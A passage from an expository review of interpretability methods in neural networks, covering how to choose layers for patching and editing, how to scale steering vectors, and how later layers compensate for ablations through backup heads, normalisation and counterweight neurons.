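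The table alone doesn't establish this, because each layer has its own probe. Suppose the probe at layer 1 reads the direction (1, 0) and the probe at layer 2 reads (0.12, 0.99). If layer 2 preserves a change of 1 along the first direction, the second probe registers only 0.12. The low persistence from layer 1 might therefore mean that neighbouring probes read different directions. Comparing the angles between the probes, or applying the layer 1 probe to later layers, would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment also measured only what later probes read, so, as Sanghavi acknowledges, it does not show that the model uses distance to classify images.

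A perturbation can also fade in one respect while growing in another, so *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks its size relative to the hidden state, from the layer where it enters, through successive regions of the network, to the final normalisation step. In Pythia models, most of the difference between early and final training checkpoints built up in the last part of that path, so a measurement one or two layers after the intervention would have missed most of it.

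Later layers can actively restore a direction that a patch has disturbed, and measuring persistence in that one direction may also hide this compensation.

### Damage that the output withstands

Deleting whole layers is the coarsest test. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining, and the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changing the first and last layers did the most damage, while the middle layers were much more tolerant. The paper proposed that models work in four stages: assembling words from tokens, building features, forming a prediction and sharpening it.

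This tolerance is less surprising because deleting a layer removes only what it adds to the residual stream. If the stream has length 100 and the layer adds a vector of length 8, deleting the layer perturbs the stream by 8%. A small loss after deletion therefore doesn't show that the layer has no function, and a fair comparison between layers requires knowing how much each one adds. This is why *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* tests perturbations of matched size in addition to skipping layers.

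Late layers can appear more robust under other kinds of damage. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, altered the weights of DistilBERT, a small language model that they used to find names in text. The earliest layers were the least robust, while in deeper layers they could replace every weight with its sign without losing accuracy. This is compatible with the finding that deleting the last layers is harmful, because a layer reduced to the signs of its weights still performs a rough version of its computation. The task also differs, since labelling names requires choosing among a few categories rather than predicting over a whole vocabulary.

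Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared the effects of the same damage at two depths in ten instruction-tuned models. The damage covered nearly the whole residual stream, except the direction of the predicted token and a few other directions along which prompts differ most. Guda either scrambled the direction of the damaged part while keeping its length, or halved its length while keeping its direction. For each of 84 varied prompts, Guda intervened once and then let the model generate 64 tokens.

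| Damage | Depth | Outputs unchanged (%) | Outputs that differ from the first token (%) | Average position of first difference, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction scrambled | 12% | 6.1 | 64.8 | 4.10 |
| Direction scrambled | 70% | 9.6 | 83.3 | 1.49 |
| Length halved | 12% | 38.8 | 12.4 | 18.03 |
| Length halved | 70% | 47.4 | 28.5 | 10.40 |

Whether models tolerate early or late damage better depends on the measure. Late damage changed the first token more often, presumably because fewer layers were left to absorb it. But it also left slightly more outputs completely unchanged, possibly because later tokens attend to stored keys and values from the damaged position. Damage at 12% depth alters these in most of the layers, while damage at 70% alters them only in the last third. This explanation is tentative because the difference in unchanged outputs is small compared with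 the variation between models.

Guda's results also appear to conflict with the failure of early direction-only changes in the calendar task, because scrambling direction at 12% depth changed nearly every output. But Guda counted any change in the text, which is much easier to produce than the shift towards a particular month that Haim and McNamee measured.

A further approach is to ask when a model no longer needs some kind of processing. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, suppress attention outputs from layer k onwards at every position except the last. For a token t, they define a critical depth as the onset layer k from which

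D(p_full, p_k) ≤ ε,

where p_full is the normal prediction at that token, p_k is the prediction with attention suppressed from layer k, D is a distance between them and ε is a chosen tolerance. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, later onsets generally changed predictions less, and the curves differed between tokens.

The general decline is nearly inevitable, because an onset at layer 20 suppresses four layers of attention and an onset at layer 2 suppresses 22. The layer at which the curve flattens would be informative, but Nishikawa and colleagues set no tolerance and report no value for this critical depth. They also show detailed results for only two prompts. They measured changes in the gap between the top two logits and in the entropy of the prediction, rather than a distance between distributions. Neither measure would change if suppression only swapped the probabilities of the two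 most likely tokens, even though the model's top prediction would be different.

### Recurrence across tasks and models

Haim and McNamee repeated their calendar experiment with days of the week and hours on a clock. The transition from input-centred to output-centred effects stayed within 2.5% of the model's depth across the three tasks, which is less than one layer. This is good evidence that the transition is stable for this kind of problem, but weak evidence for a fixed boundary across everything the model does, because all three tasks are modular arithmetic with nearly the same wording.

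*Spontaneous Context Restoration* found that the shift from corrupted to clean positions occurred on all three tasks in pretrained models, but at a depth that varied from task to task. The order of the two phases therefore seems more general than the layer where the shift occurs. This would make sense if the model can move information to the final token only after it has finished the necessary work at earlier positions, since some tasks need more of that work than others.

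Even on one task, the shape of the curve across layers can depend on the corruption, as Zhang and Nanda found for noise and token swaps. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) compares Gaussian noise with neutral replacement words on 30 prompts. Restoring the residual stream in late layers gave similar recovery with both, but the results differed in early layers because noise disrupted the inputs to the heads that assemble the trigger. Two studies may therefore disagree about early layers only because they used different corruptions.

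Layers may also appear to specialise in a domain because the target tokens, which the model has to predict, differ between domains, for example in how many are whitespace (*Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, 2026). Equalising perturbation sizes across domains left the pooled score positive in all three models, so matching sizes is no substitute for comparing similar target tokens.

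Researchers can compare layers across models more easily by expressing them as a share of total depth. Shi's two directions separated most clearly at layer 10 of 28 in Qwen (36%), 11 of 32 in Llama (34%) and 15 of 32 in Mistral (47%). These depths are similar enough to suggest where to start looking in a fourth model, but too far apart to justify reusing a layer without checking, since Llama and Mistral differ by four layers.

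### Finding a fact and editing it

The layer where a sweep peaks can seem like the natural place to edit a model. On this reasoning, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to select middle-layer MLPs, then edited the weights of one to replace a fact. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing shows which layer to edit by editing different layers and comparing each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact. Tracing was essentially no help in choosing the best MLP layer for overwriting a fact, and edits often succeeded at layers where it had found little effect. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did, so some layers are good places to edit regardless of the fact.

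Both results are consistent with how the residual stream works. Suppose the MLP at layer 15 writes "Seattle" into the stream with strength 1, and later heads copy whichever city is strongest. An edit that makes layer 5 write "Paris" with strength 3 changes the answer to "Paris", although layer 5 never held the original fact. The edit only has to happen before the heads read the stream. A successful edit therefore shows that a new answer can be inserted at that layer, which may not be one where tracing locates the existing answer.

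Hase and colleagues also tried to make editing and tracing more alike, for instance by erasing or strengthening facts. Tracing results were related to editing success in only one variant, in which the edit had to produce the correct answer from a noised prompt, much as tracing does. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success better than tracing did. This is strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose an editing layer, but weaker evidence against the claim that the traced states carry the fact, because an edit elsewhere can override those states.

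In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given set of locations and found that edits at random locations could work as well as adjusting the whole model. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable to localisation. It distinguishes methods that look for components with a large effect on the output from methods that identify a mechanism, such as the MLPs that look up facts about a subject. Edits restricted to the lookup components held up better when the question was in another format, made the old fact harder to relearn and caused fewer side effects. The two findings are compatible, because Hase and colleagues asked mainly whether an edit works at all, which is possible at many layers,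 while whether it holds up under other tests may depend more on finding the mechanism. A researcher choosing a layer to edit should test edits directly, including on rephrased questions.

### A procedure for choosing the layer

Researchers should choose the layer using data that the final test does not use, because the largest effect in a sweep across layers is partly due to chance. If patching had no real effect at any of 32 layers, and the measured effects were independent with the same standard error, the largest would still average about two standard errors above zero.

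*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) uses separate benchmarks to choose layers and to test them. The researchers scanned eight layers at three token positions on 128 questions from one benchmark, then fixed one layer at each of two positions and tested those on 512 questions from the other. At the final token, they excluded the last 10% of the network, where a patch largely copies the answer. In a model with 36 layers numbered from 0, this rules out layers 32 to 35. They patched in both directions and counted an effect as confirmed only if, in each direction, it had the same sign as in the first set of questions and a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

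In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) amplified the most active neurons of Qwen2.5-3B one layer at a time and kept the 21 layers where this improved accuracy on validation questions. Amplifying all 21 together raised accuracy on separate test questions only from 31.56% to 32.92%. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points in chemistry but fell by 5.0 in philosophy. A layer that helps on average may be a bad choice for a particular kind of question, and effects measured one layer at a time need not add up when layers are combined.

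Choosing the layer by a fixed rule before seeing any results also prevents selection bias. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses the middle layer of each model because representations are expected to be richest there. This is a reasonable default when there is too little data to split. However, a null result at one layer would not rule out an effect at other layers.

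The report should include the full curve across layers even when the main test uses only one. The curve should show every tested position, with uncertainty, and make clear which layers the researcher skipped. Percentages are unreliable where the clean and corrupted values are nearly equal, so *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* plots raw logit differences for its scrambled prompts.

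When an intervention adds a vector, the vector's length should scale with that of the residual stream. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023), Heimersheim and Turner found that the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, or by a factor of 1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3 over 48 layers. A vector of length 10 would be a 10% change to a stream of length 100, but only a 1.2% change once the stream has grown to 830. A sweep that adds a vector of fixed length could therefore show weaker steering in late layers even if those layers were just as sensitive to the same percentage change.

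*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) corrects for this by using

h ← h + α r(L) v,

where v has length 1, r(L) is the typical length of the residual stream at layer L, and α sets the relative strength. One typical length per layer is usually enough. In seven models, Guda found that the standard deviation of the length across prompts was only 2–4% of the average.

Dividing strength by the stream's length also makes models comparable. Shi used a strength of 60 in a version of Qwen with weights compressed to four bits, where the stream had a length of about 430 at layer 10. This is a 14% change, the same as a strength of 7 in a stream of length 50. Matching the length does not guarantee a natural state, though. Shi finds it reassuring that 94.2% of the steered coordinates stayed within three standard deviations of their usual mean. But about 99.7% of normally distributed values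 should fall in that range, so roughly 20 times as many coordinates as expected were outside it.

Random controls are needed here too. At a strength of 40, Shi's direction shifted judgements by an average of 1.715 logits in absolute terms, while two random directions of the same length shifted them by 0.778 and 0.640. Without these controls, a reader would overestimate how much of the effect was specific to the chosen direction. Two random directions are still too few to show how much random effects vary, and a complete sweep needs random controls at every layer because sensitivity to disruption may change with depth.

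Controls made from real activations are also useful. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* patched in states from a scrambled version of the trigger, and the logit difference stayed flat at every layer. Replacing an activation with itself, as *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* does, should change nothing, so any effect points to a software error or numerical noise.

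## How later layers offset an intervention

A component may contribute a lot to a model's output even if ablating it barely changes that output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads, known as backup heads, compensated for most of the lost contribution. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

After the knockout, Wang and colleagues searched again for heads with direct effects on the logits and took the eight strongest as the backups. In the intact model, four of these closely resemble name-mover heads, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do after one particular knockout, which may not be their main function.

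Wang and colleagues guessed that the network learned backup components because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it could still contribute to it in GPT-2.

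One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and everything after it is recomputed. On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes what the layer writes and may also break later components that rely on it.

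McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effects of all later layers. When they ablated the attention heads of layer 18 on one prompt, the attention heads of layer 20 added much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLPs also contributed to the recovery, because many of them normally lower the logit of the top answer and lowered it less after the ablation.

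A toy model shows why the total effect cannot distinguish erasure from backup. Let x equal the input u, and let the output be y = x + f, where f comes from a later component. If f = −x, the later component erases x, and y is always 0. If f is normally 0 but becomes u when x is missing, the later component is a backup, and y is always u. Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged in both cases, even though x normally supplies all of y in the backup case and is cancelled before reaching the output in the erasure case.

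After ablations at middle layers, later attention heads taking over and MLPs erasing less together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The direct effect of the ablated attention heads predicted the compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the compensation at that layer came from MLPs erasing less, so the clearest statistical case of the Hydra effect mostly doesn't involve new heads taking over.

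### Normalisation and erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in individual heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

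They averaged this over the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, and found partial repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

Heads in the last layer of Pythia models also showed repair, which is surprising because no attention head or MLP comes after them. Only the final normalisation does. It divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length, and an ablation can change that scale to S′. The change in the logit is then

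Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head reduces the residual stream's norm so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Normalisation has restored 0.19 of the 0.5 by scaling up the rest of the stream.

Rushing and Nanda checked one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been increasing it.

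They estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as a rough guide, partly because they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. They also sometimes describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored 60% of the direct effect in total, normalisation's 30% would be half of the self-repair.

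MLP neurons account for another part of the repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect. That neuron was chosen separately for each token, which makes the repair look more concentrated than it is, and Rushing and Nanda note that many other neurons changed slightly in directions that largely cancelled. The helpful neurons also differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

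Their tentative explanation for self-repair is that heads at several depths can do the same job, and the earliest one to do it also leaves a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, the signal is missing too, and a later head does the job instead. In support, they report that the backup heads start moving names when given the residual stream that the name-mover heads normally read. But previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have backups, so the explanation cannot cover every kind of head.

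### Neighbouring layers that cancel without any ablation

The work described so far found compensation by damaging the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers partly cancel each other in ordinary runs too. They measured the cosine similarity between the whole vector that each layer adds to the residual stream and the vector that the next layer adds, averaged over about 100,000 tokens.

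In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the vectors added by neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. For layers further apart, the average cosine was not negative. If two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the later layer removes 20% of what the earlier one added.

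Even a small cosine can be meaningful here, because cosines between random vectors with 4,096 coordinates have a standard deviation of only 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016. A fairer baseline accounts for the directions in which each layer usually writes. Against that baseline, a typical instance was still about three standard deviations from zero. The pattern was also absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and grew as training went on, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

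Two layers' outputs might have a negative cosine because both layers respond to something earlier, rather than because one responds to the other. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues varied how much of the earlier layer's vector the next layer received, from none to twice the normal amount. The opposition increased almost linearly with the amount. When they removed the vector, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing vector, especially early in the network. This resembles self-repair, but they caution that such extreme changes create states that never occur normally and that this effect may have a separate cause.

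The next layer cancels only some parts of the earlier layer's vector. To see which ones, researchers approximated the next layer by a linear map and looked at the fifty directions that contributed most to that vector. Many had a value near −1, which means the next layer removes whatever the earlier one adds there. Others had a value near 0.5, which means the next layer adds to it. However, these fifty directions can account for as little as 15% of the vector's variance, so it is less clear what happens to the rest.

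Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer activates several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. For example, at the final "202" of "1,808,202", a layer might activate features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would remove the wrong ones. They did not test this idea.

Only the GPT-2 and Phi families lacked the pattern, so immediate correction between layers is unlikely to explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small, even if it contributes to compensation in other models.

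### Treating an ablation as a dose

A single ablation is a poor way to study later components if they respond in proportion to a change, because it measures their response at only one point. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* instead varies the strength of the intervention. The models it studies judge whether statements are true or false, and each statement is paired with another that differs only in the fact asserted. In each of four models, one or two MLP neurons, which the study calls the core, account for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict.

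If a core neuron has the value a on a statement and a′ on its partner, the experimenter sets it to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2,

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its clean value. At λ = 0 it is at the midpoint and no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value.

Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses, but the experimenter does not choose the dose. Suppose a is 8 and a′ is 2, so a(λ) = 5 + 3λ. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, which is a dose of −1.67, beyond the partner's value of 2. Mean ablation with an average of 4 is a dose of −0.33, and resampling from a statement on which the neuron is 7 is a dose of 0.67. Three researchers using these different methods on the same neuron could therefore see quite different amounts of self-repair.

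At each dose, the study measures how much a later unit supports the correct verdict by replacing the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement and recording how far the verdict's logit margin falls. A positive contribution supports the verdict and a negative one opposes it. The proposed law is

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the unit's contribution at λ = 0 and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. The study calls units with a negative γ counterweights and units with a positive γ relays.

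Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral-7B offsets the effect of the two core neurons. On true statements, it contributed −0.771 when the core neurons were intact and +0.024 when both were set to their values on the partner statement. In a linear fit to these two contributions, the neuron's own term is their midpoint, −0.3735, and γ, which measures its dependence on the core, is half the difference between them, −0.3975.

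| Dose λ | State of the core | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | −0.3735 − 0.3975 | −0.771 |
| 0 | Midpoint | −0.3735 | −0.374 |
| −1 | Partner's values | −0.3735 + 0.3975 | +0.024 |

An ablation that happened to land at λ = 0 would raise this neuron's contribution by about 0.40. The neuron would only be opposing the verdict less, but it would look as if it had helped to repair the damage. At doses well below −1, the neuron supports the original verdict. It could still be a counterweight, because the core now points towards the wrong verdict and opposing the core favours the right one.

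The researchers fitted each line to the average contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, using one slope for true and false statements but a separate value of "own" for each. Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers then tested the lines at doses of ½ and −½, which they had not used for fitting. The median error was at most 9% of a unit's range of responses, and the lines explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. Beyond −1 the responses levelled off, so the law covers only the natural range.

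The method was also tried on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven had a negative slope.

### Standing opposition or a component that switches on

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes that self-repair is a standing response, already present in the intact model, that an ablation releases. The alternative is that a backup stays inactive until something fails and then switches on. The straight lines are evidence against a sudden switch, as is the nearly linear response that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighbouring layers. The late MLPs and neurons that oppose the answer in the intact model fit the standing-response view particularly well.

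The straight lines are weaker evidence than they look, because they describe averages over several hundred pairs of statements. If a unit switched on suddenly for every pair, but at a dose that varied evenly from 1 to −1 between pairs, the average would still be a straight line. Plotting the response for single pairs would help distinguish sudden switching from a gradual response. The held-out half doses lie between the fitted ones, so, as the researchers acknowledge, that test shows that the response is smooth but doesn't rule out other smooth curves.

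A unit with a negative slope can still support the answer in the intact model. If own is 1.0 and γ is −0.5, the unit contributes 0.5 with the core intact and 1.0 at the midpoint, so it helps in both cases, and more after the ablation. The backup name-mover heads seem to behave this way as a group. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that they directly added 0.57 to the logit difference before the name-mover heads were removed and 1.68 afterwards. Most people would call that a backup taking over part of the work. The dose account describes how gradually this happens, but it doesn't show whether "backup" is the wrong word.

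Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial part of self-repair to normalisation, while *Every Ablation Is a Dose* finds that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the compensation it checked. The results probably differ because the dose experiments replace a neuron's value with one from a closely matched statement, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector the way removing a whole head does.

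The researchers chose the 81 units because their output promotes or suppresses words related to truth and falsity, and studied them on one task at one token position. The share of counterweights could be quite different for other units, tasks or positions.

### Finding backups by ablating twice

In the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup has the same output as an irrelevant component, and ablating either changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that no score calculated for single components in the intact model can always distinguish the two. It measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows.

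For example, suppose that ablating head A has an effect of 0.01 in the intact model and 0.30 after the primary heads are removed, while ablating head B has an effect of 0.40 in both cases. The method ranks heads by how much their effect grows, so it ranks A (0.29) above B (0), even though B has the larger effect in both cases. An ablation's effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability, so the method does not require a known correct answer.

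The researchers removed the three name-mover heads and ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small. They scored each ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen backup head from the published list ranks above a randomly chosen head not on the list. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Best score using only the model without its name-mover heads | 0.767 |
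| Growth between the two | 0.941 |
| Growth, with normalisation held fixed | 0.983 |

A gradient estimate compared between the same two states did almost as well, at 0.938, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the states rather than from the particular measure of effect. The improvement also appeared when normalisation was held fixed, so rescaling is not the source of the signal.

Removing any three important heads might make the others matter more, so the researchers also needed a control for the amount of damage. They generated 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name-mover heads in depth, in damage to the task and in how far their removal moved the output. Removing these sets gave an average score of only 0.40. This is strong evidence that the method's results depend on which heads are missing.

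To test whether the backups were responsible for the repair, the researchers removed the name-mover heads but held the backups at their original outputs, so that they could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding the method's own top eight heads fixed instead lowered it by 0.90. The method's list evidently differs from the published one, but the heads it adds may also help with the repair.

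The results are weaker outside this circuit. In twelve further tests on other groups of heads, growth agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Someone must also supply the right primary heads, so the method is better suited to completing a circuit than to finding one.

### Is it the content or the size of the change?

Removing a component changes the residual stream by some vector. The output might get worse because the model has lost information, or because that part of the network is sensitive to any change of that length. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) separates these explanations with a control that can be used at any layer. For example, if mean ablation changes the stream by (3, 0, −4), the control shuffles the coordinates and adds (−4, 3, 0) instead. Both vectors have length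 5 and are added at the same point, but the shuffled one has no particular relation to what the component computed.

One study tested image classifiers on 50,000 images. In MambaVision, which combines attention with another way of mixing information across an image, ablating one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.11–0.34 percentage points, depending on the model's size. In the smallest version, a control that shuffled the changes lowered accuracy by almost exactly as much. This control can detect lost content, since in a model that uses only attention, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones.

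Removing MambaVision's blocks one at a time understates how much their content matters. Removing all blocks of one type did 3.7–8.4 times as much damage as the individual removals added together, and far more than shuffled changes to the same blocks. When only one block was removed, the remaining blocks had evidently compensated for the lost content. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, however, shuffled changes could reproduce most of the extra damage if they preserved the alignment between the two changes. A joint effect larger than the sum of its parts is therefore not enough to prove backup. These are vision models, so the proportions may not carry over to language models, but the shuffling control is easy to reuse.

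### Comparing early and late interventions

The earlier an intervention is, the more layers come after it that can offset its effect. Suppose two components each directly add 1.0 to the correct logit, and every later layer removes 10% of any change that reaches it. Ablating a component with 20 layers after it would lower the logit by 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, while ablating one with two layers after it would lower it by 0.81. The later component would seem almost seven times as important, even though both directly add the same amount to the logit.

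The bias can also go the other way, because later layers use what earlier ones compute. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. The damage spreads through the later layers that depend on them. A curve of ablation effects across depth therefore reflects what each layer contributes, how much later layers rely on it, and how much they compensate for its loss. This compensation may partly explain why models tolerate the deletion of middle layers. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) reports signs of similar overlap between layers in models for tabular data.

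Researchers find more self-repair among late heads partly because of how they measure it. If an early head has a direct effect of 0.01 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.5, Rushing and Nanda's formula gives −0.5 + 0.01 = −0.49, which they would describe as breakage in later layers. Those layers might have kept the loss from reaching 2.0, but the formula would not show this because it compares the result only with the head's direct effect.

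Researchers can test how much later layers offset an intervention by holding only the suspected backups fixed, as in the co-ablation experiment, and measuring how much the effect grows. This is more useful than holding every later component at its clean value, which leaves only the tiny direct effect of an early component and so does not make the depths comparable. Normalisation needs a separate check because it can offset a change even in the last layer.

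The intervention should also be equally strong at each layer being compared. Zero ablation might amount to a dose of −1.67 at one layer and 0 at another, so the responses would differ even if the later components were equally sensitive. Measuring several doses within the natural range at each layer and comparing the slopes avoids this problem.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that correction by the next layer may also be one reason researchers often have to amplify features so strongly when steering a model, though they have not tested this. If they are right, a vector added in the first two-thirds of the network would have to be scaled up more than the same vector added later, even after allowing for the residual stream's growing norm.

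Layers can differ in how sensitive they are to any change. In MambaVision, the attention blocks come last within each stage, and changes at their positions did several times as much damage per unit of size as changes at the earlier blocks. Shuffled changes showed nearly the same difference, so it was mostly due to the blocks' positions rather than what they computed. A comparison of early and late layers in a language model needs the same shuffled control at every depth.
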